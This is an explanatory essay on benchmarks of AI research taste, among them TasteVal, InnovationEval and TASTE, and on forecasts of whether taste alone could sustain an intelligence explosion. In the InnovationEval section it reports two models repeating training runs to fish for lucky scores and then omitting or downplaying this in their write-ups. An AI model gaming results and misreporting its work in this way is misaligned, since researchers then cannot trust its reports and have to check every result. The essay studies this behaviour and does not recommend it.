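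In a LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators distinguished taste in easy-to-verify research from taste in hard-to-verify research. The creator was unsure how far training on one hard-to-verify benchmark would improve performance on others, since AI systems would probably be much stronger already if such gains transferred easily. An AI could therefore become excellent at experiments with quick, reliable scores while remaining mediocre at choosing what to work on.

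How much that would slow progress again depends on how rare great ideas are. If problems differ only modestly in value, people could keep choosing them with little loss of progress. If a few problems are worth far more than the rest, most of the benefit of taste could come from finding them, which *TasteVal* leaves out.

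## How good is the research taste of AI systems?

Until recently, forecasters had to rely on experts' guesses about how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments. Several groups have now measured this, and their results seem to conflict. In one test, the best AI system needed less than half as much compute as human experts to reach the same result. In another, leading systems used thousands of hours of chip time and achieved at most 15% of an improvement that people had already published.

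### Separating the researcher from the coder

The most detailed test is *TasteVal*, which Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn of P-Zero Research published in October 2026. It tests how well a model designs experiments and interprets the results when someone else has chosen the problem. It measures each attempt by its actual outcome, which is a score on data that the researcher never saw.

The eight tasks include selecting training text, training language models from scratch, modelling human preferences and making a model withstand hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn made sure the best possible score is far above what experts score, so the test can rank much better models later.

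The model under test, the Researcher, describes experiments but doesn't run them. The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, runs them on a single H100 chip and reports the results. The Researcher then chooses what to try next, and this repeats until the experiments have used 40 hours of chip time or five days have passed. During that time the Researcher can think without a set limit, search the web, watch a run's progress and cancel it. An automatic monitor sends back any report in which the Coder interprets a result or suggests a next step, because the Coder's taste would otherwise affect the measurement.

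The 24 human experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA. They used the same Coder under the same limits, and could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Each of 20 AI models made six attempts per task, and all six count towards its result. The test therefore favours the experts, because it compares a model's typical attempt with the best attempt from about three experts.

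### From scores to a taste multiplier

Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the final score of whichever did worse:

taste multiplier = compute the expert needed to reach that score ÷ compute the model needed to reach it

The weaker attempt counts as having used its whole time budget. If the best expert finishes with a score of 1 after 40 hours, while a model passes 1 after 20 hours and ends at 1.5, the model's multiplier is 40 ÷ 20, or 2. A model that does worse than the experts gets a multiplier below 1. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, has a multiplier of 0.07, which means that the experts needed about 3 hours to match what o1 achieved in 40. A geometric mean combines the attempts and tasks, so a model with a multiplier of 4 on one task and 0.25 on another gets 1 overall.

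This ratio doesn't work for models far below or above the human level. If a model never reaches the score of the expert's first submission, the expert's results can't show how weak it is. If a model far exceeds the expert's best score, the ratio measures only how quickly it reached that score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore added GPT-4 and Opus 5.0 as further reference points, and they compare each model with the reference closest in age. For example, if a new model is 1.5 times as efficient as Opus 5.0, which is 1.2 times as efficient as the experts, the new model's multiplier is 1.8.

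The figures for the newest models depend on a chain of comparisons, and the ratio between two references varies by up to a factor of nine across tasks. But comparing every model directly with the experts barely changes the recent trend.

Splitting the work between two agents could also have hidden some skill, because a researcher who never sees the code may miss something. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore let Opus 4.8 do both jobs. With the same compute, it made about three times as many training runs as when the jobs were split, but did no better. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 for the split jobs, a difference well within the margin of error.

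### Past the best expert

The table gives results for some of the models. Opus and Fable are Anthropic's models, and the others are OpenAI's. The scores in the last column don't account for how much compute a model used along the way. On this scale, a deliberately poor submission scores 0 and the best expert's submission scores 1.

| Model | Taste multiplier | 95% interval | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
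| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.14 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.21 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16 to 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 | 1.01 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 0.69 to 2.33 | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77 to 3.02 | 1.13 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75 to 3.70 | 1.09 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 | 1.14 |

Opus 5.5 beats the expert baseline, but the intervals for the three models just above it in the table include 1. The intervals are wide mainly because there are only eight tasks and a multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused one task. If every model and the experts are scored on the other seven, its multiplier is 2.25.

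Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident about the trend. Between mid-2023 and December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months. Since the release of GPT-5.2 that December, it has doubled every 3.0 months, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0. Most of their checks support this change of pace. When they exclude the two newest models, 82% of their resampled datasets still show a break in the trend.

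Final scores have doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no such break. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the final score rose 2.4-fold and the taste multiplier rose fourfold. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the final score rose only 1.6-fold, but the multiplier rose eightfold.

A likely reason is that research on a fixed problem has diminishing returns. The first experiments bring large gains, while the last few per cent can take most of the budget. Once a model gets close to the experts' final score, a small further improvement is equivalent to a lot of extra compute. The recent acceleration may partly reflect models reaching the stage where the experts' own progress had flattened out. If this explanation is right, the doubling time should be longer when attempts end earlier. It is, although it stays within the original interval for attempts with at least 10 hours of compute. The saving in compute is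 real either way and would matter to a company short of chips, but the figure of 3.0 months could be quite different for problems on which progress flattens out later.

The models are also much cheaper than the experts. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including about $100 for the chip, while an expert's attempt cost $9,123. A company could spend some of the savings on more reasoning. Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting and 1.29 at its highest. Jaffe and Sherburn also built a version that couldn't idle during an experiment until it had written 200,000 tokens. This version often predicted results in numbers, set conditions for stopping a run and searched the literature more widely. It was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary version, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes the possibility of no gain.

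### What the experts still do better

The models lack the strongest experts' habit of measuring random variation first. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run with a different random seed, so it was less able to tell a real gain from luck. It also put several training runs into each experiment and cancelled fewer than one experiment per attempt, usually because of a bug. The experts typically changed one thing at a time and cancelled about five experiments per attempt. These habits already lower the models' multipliers, so models with better habits would presumably score higher.

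A researcher who can foresee a result doesn't need to run the experiment. To measure foresight, Jaffe and Sherburn gave models the descriptions of 1,173 experiments from the benchmark, along with earlier results from the same attempts, and asked them to predict the scores. They measured errors relative to how much scores had typically changed between experiments. Always guessing that the score will stay the same gives an average error of 0.61, and random variation in training keeps the lowest achievable error at about 0.21. The best models are roughly halfway between the two, and at the current rate they would not close 90% of the gap until late 2030. Because progress is so slow, better foresight probably doesn't explain the sudden rise in the taste multiplier.

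Models also depend on a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The 0.54 understates its ability, because it compares a model working without scores to experts who could see theirs. The older Opus 4.5's multiplier fell by a similar proportion, so there is no sign that newer models are improving more slowly when the score is hidden.

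The two models handled the missing score differently. Opus 5.0 often guessed what the hidden data looked like and built its own test from similar public data. Opus 4.5 mostly held back some of the training data to test on, and the results often predicted the real score poorly. Choosing a good stand-in for the real goal is part of research taste, and Opus 5.0 seems to have been better at it here.

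### Recipes rather than inventions

To check whether the models had come up with anything new, Jaffe and Sherburn also had Fable 5.0 search the literature for the ideas behind 540 final submissions, 30 from each of 18 models. Below a multiplier of 0.5, most submissions only tuned a known recipe, while above it most combined several published components. Submissions that changed the structure of a component were rare before GPT-5.6 Sol. No submission contained a new component, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts.

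The human experts didn't invent any components either, so the result isn't evidence that models are less original than people. With 40 hours of chip time and a large literature to borrow from, combining published ideas may be the best strategy. Testing originality would require a problem that can't be solved by combining published ideas.

### Finding a new method from scratch

Epoch AI built InnovationEval to provide such a problem, and *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. The test uses Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Owen and Bye asked models that had never seen the SDPO paper to develop a new training technique that would beat a strong existing method. The models had to find the idea, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results,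 so the test covers coding as well as taste. It again measures the realised outcome, here the share of SDPO's improvement that a model achieves.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time (75 times the budget in *TasteVal*) and no internet access. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower and seems to have copied methods that Sol had access to. Owen and Bye credit it with 15% of SDPO's gain after comparing results at equal training times and leaving out scores that came from luck.

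Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation made their methods look better. Their transcripts show they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol's write-up left them out. Owen and Bye are unsure how far this was intentional cheating rather than confusion. Either way, a person would have to check every result. Repeating runs this way helps less in *TasteVal*, because the final score comes from data that the Researcher can't see.

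Taste doesn't fully explain the low score. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out while Owen and Bye were finishing the study, showed signs of having memorised the SDPO paper but still didn't match its result. Astra did best, partially reconstructing SDPO without naming the source. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when given the paper's text. These models didn't need to find the idea, so their trouble was making it work. Giving up on a good idea too early is partly a failure of taste, but the test can't separate that from faulty code.

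SDPO is also a hard standard to match, because most researchers have some projects that fail and mostly publish the ones that work. A typical research team with 3,000 hours of chip time might not find anything as good either. Owen and Bye report only a few attempts at one problem, which is enough to show that these models can't reliably do such work, but not how far behind a typical team they are.

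Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had an AI system attempt two whole research projects. The research questions came from two papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference, and the papers' original authors assessed the system's work. One project was to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was to build a fault detector for a type of neural network. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese account from the publisher of *Nature*, reports that the system ran on Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each project. The original authors gave it 2 out of 6 for one project and 1 out of 6 for the other.

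The system did the engineering well. It completed hundreds of experiments within days, wrote a plausible literature review and caught some of its own fabrications. But its judgement was poor. It settled on a hypothesis too early and didn't go back when the method failed. It also reviewed its own work too leniently and narrowed its claims until they meant very little. It left much of its time and computing credit unused, so compute wasn't the constraint. Some other researchers think stricter scaffolding would fix part of the problem. As reviewers, the original authors may have favoured approaches like their own, though they know the problems better than any other reviewer would.

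Opus 4.8, which did so badly on these projects, has a taste multiplier of 0.84 in *TasteVal*. The same model can therefore be close to the best expert at improving a score and still do poor research when it has to decide what counts as a worthwhile result.

### The next step in a real investigation

Most research decisions are smaller than the choice of a project. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic tested one such decision, what to do next, using records of its researchers' sessions with Claude between January and March 2026. The researchers were working on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction before the session recovered. It showed various Claude models only the work up to each moment and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session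 had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step.

Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. These figures don't show that the models have better judgement than the researchers, because the examples include only moments when the researcher chose badly. They leave out moments when the researcher chose well and the model might have gone wrong. Anthropic itself says that the comparison is not like-for-like.

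The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, because the selection of moments was equally favourable to both models. But with only 129 moments, the difference is about twice its standard error, so the true improvement could be much smaller or larger. The judge had information about where the researcher's choice led, but had to predict the outcome of the model's suggestion, which nobody carried out. The judge, a Claude model, may also be biased towards suggestions from other Claude models.

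### Judging ideas before anyone tries them

Anthropic's TASTE benchmark tests judgement at the start of a project, when there may be no results to learn from, by comparing it with expert opinion. Baig and colleagues used Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals for AI safety research, then had ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience rate them. At first the researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% after the researchers had discussed the proposals in pairs and Baig and colleagues had kept only strong preferences. It was about 77% for the final 92 pairs of proposals, in which one proposal was clearly ahead.

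Fable 5 chose the experts' favourite in 60% of the pairs, and the other models' results were indistinguishable from chance. With so few pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. Some of the mistakes had superficial causes. Models changed their estimates by up to 25 percentage points when they saw the two proposals in the opposite order. They also gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which was not far below the researchers' score.

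The experts' low initial agreement suggests that even experienced people can't judge a project well from a written proposal. If so, a model that matched their opinions perfectly might still fail to pick the projects that succeed.

Citations can be used to measure research taste without experts. In *TastyBench* (2025), Parv Mahajan and colleagues ranked 38 papers from early 2024 about improving language models through reinforcement learning, based on how quickly they had gathered citations. They removed the results from the papers' abstracts and asked models to choose between the remaining ideas. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally poor at predicting the ranking, and longer descriptions of the methods didn't help much. These models are now about a year old, and chance has a large effect on a ranking of 38 papers on similar subjects.

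Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, got much better results by training models on citations. They matched papers by field and date to make about 720,000 pairs in which one paper had far more citations than the other, and rewarded a model for picking the more cited one. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the right paper whichever was shown first. Training raised the accuracy of an open model with 30 billion parameters from 69.7% to 82.7%. The trained model did just as well on papers published after its training data ended. A version trained only on computer science also improved in mathematics and physics, so the model had learned something more general than which topics are popular in one field.

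The two studies' results probably differ partly because Tong and colleagues gave the models titles and full abstracts, which usually report how well a method worked. A researcher choosing a project doesn't have that information. *TastyBench* removed it, and the models did badly. Tong and colleagues also used only pairs of papers with a large difference in citations, which makes the choice easier.

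They then used a smaller trained judge to teach another model to propose research ideas. Three leading AI models preferred this model's proposals to those of its untrained version about four times out of five. The experiment shows that a model can learn to write proposals that other models expect to be influential. Nobody tried any of the ideas, so it doesn't show whether the research would succeed.

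### Why a model can pass one test and fail another

The tests rank the models in different orders. Opus 5.0 has a taste multiplier above 1 in *TasteVal* but performs near chance on TASTE. GPT-5.4 has a multiplier of only 0.21, but in the study by Tong and colleagues it picked the more cited paper 81.6% of the time without special training, almost as often as their trained model. Skill at running a series of experiments is evidently different from skill at guessing what other researchers will value. The first skill matters more for forecasts of AI progress, because companies gain from methods that work whether or not anyone would have cited them.

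*TasteVal* and InnovationEval are harder to reconcile, since both use realised outcomes. Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. GPT-5.6 Sol, which achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, has a taste multiplier of 0.59, so it did worse than the experts in *TasteVal* too. The models with multipliers well above 1 are newer, and InnovationEval couldn't test them fairly because their training data already covered the SDPO paper.

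The human baselines also differed. *TasteVal* compared models with a few experts who had 40 hours of chip time and a problem they had only just seen, whereas InnovationEval compared them with a successful published method. A model could easily beat those experts and still lose to the published method.

The rest of the difference probably comes from feedback. Scoring a submission in *TasteVal* usually takes less than ten minutes and involves little noise, so a model can try a reasonable guess and correct it from the result. It can also get most of the way to a good score with published components. By contrast, InnovationEval started from a method that was already strong, combining familiar ideas was not enough, and the gains were small enough to be confused with random variation. Under those conditions, handling noise poorly and dropping ideas too early hurt performance much more.

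An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 fits this explanation. Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, and gave them a clear measure of progress. The agents designed all the experiments themselves. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the two people. Even so, they could clearly make headway on an open research problem when they could measure their progress. But their solution didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models, so the score was an imperfect guide to what the researchers wanted.

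On this evidence, the best models match or exceed good human experts when they are given a problem that can be scored quickly and reliably. They are weaker when they have to build their own measure of progress, and much weaker when they have to find and establish a new method from start to finish. How well they choose which problems to work on is largely unknown. TASTE comes closest to testing this, but only against the opinions of a few researchers. None of these studies let a model choose its own problem and then measured the results.

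Owen and Bye plan to extend and repeat InnovationEval, which could show whether the rapid improvement in *TasteVal* also applies to inventing methods. They will need papers that the newest models haven't seen, and SDPO no longer qualified when they published their first results.

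## Could better taste alone keep progress accelerating?

An AI with better research taste learns more from each experiment. Its discoveries improve the next model, which may have even better taste. If this loop is strong enough, AI progress could keep accelerating even if the developer added no chips and coding stopped improving. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues call this a taste-only singularity, in which each doubling of AI capability takes less time than the last. Their AI Futures Model, published in December 2025, gives a condition for it and a rough estimate of its likelihood.

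### Three stages

The model follows a leading AI company through three stages. The first ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a whole coding staff. To estimate when it will arrive, the forecasters extrapolate METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete with a given reliability, and pick the horizon they think it would need. They then adjust for slower growth in chips and staff, for AI's help with research, and for the possibility that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last.

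In the second stage, AI catches up with people in research taste, until the Superhuman AI Researcher makes human researchers obsolete. The length of this stage depends on how much faster automated coding makes research, how good AI's taste already is, and how fast it improves. With Kokotajlo's original settings, AI has the taste of a median researcher at an AI company by the time it makes coding about ten times faster.

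In the third stage, AI does all the research, and the simulations continue to superintelligence. The forecasters define superintelligence as AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as the best humans are ahead of the median professional. Some simulated companies get there within months, while others stall and need more chips.

### Why coding matters less and taste doesn't

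The same equations govern all three stages. Kwa summarised them in a comment on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, and the central one is

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Experiment throughput is the amount of experimenting the company gets done. The model calculates it from coding labour and experiment compute, using a CES function with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.87, so each is a fairly good but incomplete substitute for the other. The model also assumes that coders get in each other's way, so that a hundred times as many coders are worth only as much as the original staff working ten times faster.

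Suppose coding and compute start with equal weight and the company can't add chips. A hundredfold increase in coding labour raises throughput 2.9-fold, the next hundredfold increase raises it 2.3-fold, and the one after that raises it just under twofold. With unlimited coding labour, throughput levels off at nearly 90 times its starting value, but the forecasters' 90% interval for this ceiling runs from 2 to 201 times.

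Doubling taste, by contrast, doubles research effort however much coding labour the company has. Better taste therefore accounts for most of the acceleration in the fastest simulated explosions.

The model measures an AI's taste in standard deviations of human skill, and each doubling of effective compute adds a fixed number of standard deviations. Each one multiplies taste by about 1.5, so taste grows as a power of effective compute. An AI replaces every researcher whose taste is worse than its own, and the company's taste is the average of whoever remains. The gains are small while AI replaces only the weakest researchers and grow once everyone relies on the AI's judgement.

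### The condition for a taste-only singularity

To isolate taste, hold coding and all chips fixed, so that experiment throughput stays constant. Effective compute, E, then rises only as fast as software efficiency, S. If taste is proportional to E^m, then *m* is the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles. Research effort is proportional to taste, so the Jones equation becomes

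growth rate of S = constant × S^m ÷ S^β = constant × S^(m−β)

where β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When S doubles, its growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(m−β), so

length of next doubling ÷ length of this one = 2^−(m−β)

If m is greater than β, each doubling takes less time than the last, and there is a taste-only singularity. This is the earlier condition that r must exceed 1, with m in place of λ. The table shows two illustrative cases and the borderline between them, assuming the first doubling takes three months.

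| m − β | Each doubling compared with the last | First ten doublings | Next ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.87 times as long | 17 months | 4 months |
| 0 | the same | 30 months | 30 months |
| −0.1 | 1.07 times as long | 42 months | 84 months |

In the first case, doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 23 months. Real progress would hit some limit before then, but the forecasters leave such limits out of this calculation. In the last case, progress slows steadily, but effective compute still rises a thousandfold in three and a half years.

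It would be hard to tell early on whether progress was accelerating or slowing. After three doublings, the accelerating company would be less than two months ahead of the slowing one.

In the median case with Lifland's parameters, m is 0.248 and β is 0.315, so taste alone isn't quite enough to keep progress accelerating. Each doubling of effective compute (E) takes about 5% longer than the one before. The forecasters report a slowdown of 20% because they count doublings of the progress speed-up instead. With taste alone, the speed-up grows as E^m, so doubling it takes about four doublings of effective compute, and the four 5% delays compound to roughly 20%.

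The results vary widely around the median. In 38% of the simulations with Lifland's parameters, successive doublings get faster. In 17%, they speed up at least as sharply as in the model behind *AI 2027*, the scenario that the same group published in April 2025. In that model, each doubling of the speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the last.

Most of the difference between the two models comes from the assumed growth of taste. Nobody had measured that growth in 2025, so the forecasters looked at how quickly AI had moved through the human range in other abilities and assumed that taste would improve at a similar rate.

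### What the forecasters themselves expect

Kokotajlo and Lifland both adjust the model's output. In December 2025 Lifland's simulations gave a median date of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. He moved it to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data, which the model leaves out. He had made a similar correction to the group's previous model and was glad he had. Kokotajlo moved his median back by a year, to about 2030, with the Superhuman AI Researcher following in 2031.

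They adjusted their forecasts for the next stage in the opposite direction. Lifland's median simulation takes five years to get from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, but his own median forecast was two years and Kokotajlo's was one and a half. Lifland raised the chance of it taking less than a year from 26% to 30%, and less than three years from 43% to 60%. One of his reasons was that AI would also speed up chip design and production, which is not part of a software-driven explosion. The other was that a company with vast amounts of labour could switch to research that needs less compute.

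These figures don't measure the chance of a taste-only singularity, because the simulated company also keeps buying chips and improving its coding. It can therefore reach superintelligence quickly even if better taste alone wouldn't keep progress accelerating. Kokotajlo also trusts the model less on the speed of this last stretch than on dates. He thinks disputes about how to model that stretch matter more than evidence about particular parameters.

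In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. One reason they gave was switching to a newer version of METR's time-horizon test. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again. The forecasters said better modelling and evidence had left them somewhat more confident.

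### Putting measured taste into the model

*TasteVal* supplied the measurement that the forecasters had lacked. To use it, Jaffe and Sherburn had to express the growth of taste relative to general ability rather than calendar time, so they used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for a model's general ability. The taste multiplier of leading models doubled every 15.7 ECI points before GPT-5.2 and has doubled every 4.6 points since.

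Kokotajlo's August 2026 parameters imply a doubling about every 8 points. Jaffe and Sherburn changed this figure to 4.6, kept everything else the same and ran 10,000 simulations.

| | Kokotajlo's parameters | With *TasteVal*'s rate |
|---|---|---|
| Taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | mid-2030 | late 2028 |
| Superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Jaffe and Sherburn call these results "naive extrapolations, not forecasts". The calculation needs four assumptions:

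- Taste improves as fast per ECI point in frontier research as on *TasteVal*'s tasks, which use one chip and give quick, reliable scores.
- The rate since GPT-5.2 continues for as long as the forecast runs.
- The parts of taste that the benchmark leaves out, such as choosing problems, improve just as quickly.
- Kokotajlo's other parameters are right.

The second assumption is shaky even if the benchmark is a perfect guide to real research. The 95% interval for the recent rate is 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling, which includes the value Kokotajlo was already using. If the earlier rate of 15.7 returned, the chance of a taste-only singularity would presumably fall below 51%. The recent jump may also be partly due to models nearing the experts' final scores.

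The third assumption looks doubtful too, because models do much worse when they have to decide what is worth achieving. But companies may not yet be training models directly for experimental taste, and doing so could speed up its growth. Jaffe and Sherburn also suspect that taste is growing faster in research that runs many experiments at once, which their benchmark doesn't measure.

The jump from 51% to 88% mainly shows how much the forecast depends on this one rate. Testing a longer run of models, or using larger problems in the test, would help settle the question more than most refinements to other parts of the forecasting model.

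### Does taste grow without more experiments?

A commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* questioned whether taste should grow with effective compute at all. On this view, taste is a set of rules of thumb that researchers learn from experiments, their own or ones they read about. These rules go out of date, so a researcher who learned what works in small language models may have poor instincts about much larger ones. An AI could learn a lot from every textbook and expert interview, but only once, and after that it would need a steady supply of new results.

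This is a serious problem for a taste-only singularity, because the condition holds experiment throughput fixed while taste keeps doubling. If the commenter is right, taste would rise quickly at first and then only as fast as the experiments allowed. Better software might let an AI learn more from each result, which would take its taste further. *TasteVal* can't settle the question, because the models it tested came from companies whose supply of chips and experiments was growing.

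Kwa doubted that the pattern of human taste extends far beyond the human range. Under the formula, an AI nine standard deviations above the median would have about 50 times the median taste, and he had no idea whether ideas that much better exist. Lifland replied that taste in the model levels off as it approaches a limit, and that the formula is a good approximation around the human range. A survey of 12 people gave some support for the approximation, though he warned against relying on the survey much. He did not say in either reply how far above the best humans the approximation holds.

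Kwa also thought that averaging everyone's taste undervalues the best people, who can set the direction for the whole company. Lifland agreed that another way of combining researchers might be better, but the group hadn't had time to build one. The model also leaves out the possibility that people and AI are good at judging different things. Both omissions affect the second stage more than the third, in which no human researchers remain.

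The condition further assumes that better software is always as good as more training compute. Some of the largest past gains appeared only as training runs grew. Cunningham and colleagues show what could happen in an extreme case, with the formula

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help until A reaches T, and then do nothing until the company gets more chips. Excellent taste couldn't get around that limit. Cunningham and colleagues also offer a reply. Companies may have found methods suited to ever larger runs because they were planning ever larger runs, and had little reason to look for methods that would keep improving a model of fixed size. If so, researchers with a fixed stock of chips might find different ideas.

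Other complaints concern the first stage. The model has 33 parameters, and Kwa found that changing one of them, which controls whether doublings of the time horizon get easier, could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He also thought requiring a time horizon as long as 125 years was excessive. Kokotajlo agreed and had set a lower requirement in his own version. The modellers replied that they use the time horizon only to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, and that other methods could estimate this too. These complaints weaken confidence in the dates, but the comparison between m and β doesn't depend on the time horizon.

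### Fifteen per cent per point

Cunningham and colleagues approached the feedback loop without modelling taste. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September 2026, they ask whether AI progress would accelerate with no growth in people or chips. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

returns to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained from better software > 1

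They estimate that the first quantity, returns, is 1, because software efficiency and research inputs both tripled each year. For the last, they find that ECI rises by about 6.5 points when effective compute grows by a factor of *e*, or about 4.5 points per doubling. The middle quantity therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or 0.154, which means each extra ECI point must raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

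The actual gain per point appears to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. If researchers had no uplift then and have since reached the fourfold level that Anthropic's staff reported, the gain was about 9% per point. Kwa's estimate of 2.5 would make it 6%. Both figures are generous, because they describe people's output and research also depends on compute. But they are averages over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the latest points to be worth more than the early ones.

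The threshold is uncertain too. If software progress is tenfold a year, as Anson Ho estimates, the returns to research would roughly double and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, below the 9% estimate. But research inputs may also be growing faster, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation therefore gives only weak evidence that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining.

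### What taste adds to that calculation

In their equations, more capable AI researchers get more done with each unit of computing spent on running them, and the parameter γ (gamma) measures this gain. If a company spends a share K of its research budget on running AI researchers, each ECI point raises research effort by γ × K. Cunningham and colleagues put γ between 0.15 and 0.3 and left research taste for future work.

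Jaffe and Sherburn added it. If taste doubles every 4.6 points, each point makes experiments worth about 15% more compute, since ln 2 ÷ 4.6 is 0.151. With a share X of the budget going to experiments that AI directs, the condition becomes

γ × K + 0.151 × X > 0.154

The table shows the value of γ that a fully automated company would need, with no money going to human researchers.

| Share of budget spent on experiments | γ needed without taste | γ needed with taste |
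|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.21 | 0.155 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 0.157 |
| 75% | 0.62 | 0.163 |
| 95% | 3.1 | 0.21 |

Without taste, a company that spends at least half its budget on experiments can't meet the condition for any γ in the estimated range. Its AI researchers get better, but they are too small a part of the research effort. Adding taste also makes the experiments more valuable. The budget split then hardly matters, and progress sustains itself over most of the range for γ.

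Better taste alone can keep progress accelerating only if AI directs almost everything. If a third of the budget still goes to human researchers, the condition holds only for values of γ in the upper half of the range, and it fails for every value in the range once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. The result also depends on *TasteVal*'s central estimate. At the slow end of the interval, with a doubling every 8.8 points, a fully automated company that spends three quarters of its budget on experiments would need a γ of 0.38, which is above the range.

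Taste could also be counted twice. A better AI researcher may get more done partly because it chooses better experiments, in which case γ already includes some taste. Jaffe and Sherburn assume that γ includes none.

Cunningham and colleagues raise a further possibility that fits *TasteVal*'s tasks well. AI could keep improving at research that can be scored quickly and reliably, while its broader abilities improve much more slowly. Algorithms would then become more efficient at an accelerating rate, but the wider economy might see little benefit. The researchers think spillovers are possible, for instance if a system built to raise scores discovered a much better way for AI to learn.

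### More tasks or cheaper work?

In the usual models, enough weak researchers equal one strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His own model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much of that work it does with a given amount of computing.

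An explosion needs AI to quickly become both cheaper to run and able to do more tasks. If AI gets cheaper to run but people still have to do some of the tasks, those tasks limit total research output. The formula for this limit is the same as for free coding, except that the share of tasks AI can do replaces the share of time that coding took. If people still do a tenth of the tasks and σ is 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, research can reach at most about 370 times what the human staff could do alone. If AI instead takes on more tasks without getting cheaper to run, the company has to spread the same chips over more kinds of work, and its artificial workforce doesn't grow.

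Tadepalli expresses each requirement as a return to research that must exceed 1. For efficiency, he estimates that each year AI became about 2.5 times cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance, while research staff grew about 2.4-fold. This gives a return of 1.07, which is barely enough.

For capability, he combines the growth of METR's time horizon with the lengths of the 96 tasks in METR's test. If longer tasks follow the same pattern, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work AI can't yet do. Counting only the growth from better software, he gets returns of 3.45.

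Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of his simulations, but he warns that the data are too poor to treat this as the probability of an explosion. The return to efficiency is the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations, and learning how fast efficiency really grows would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs.

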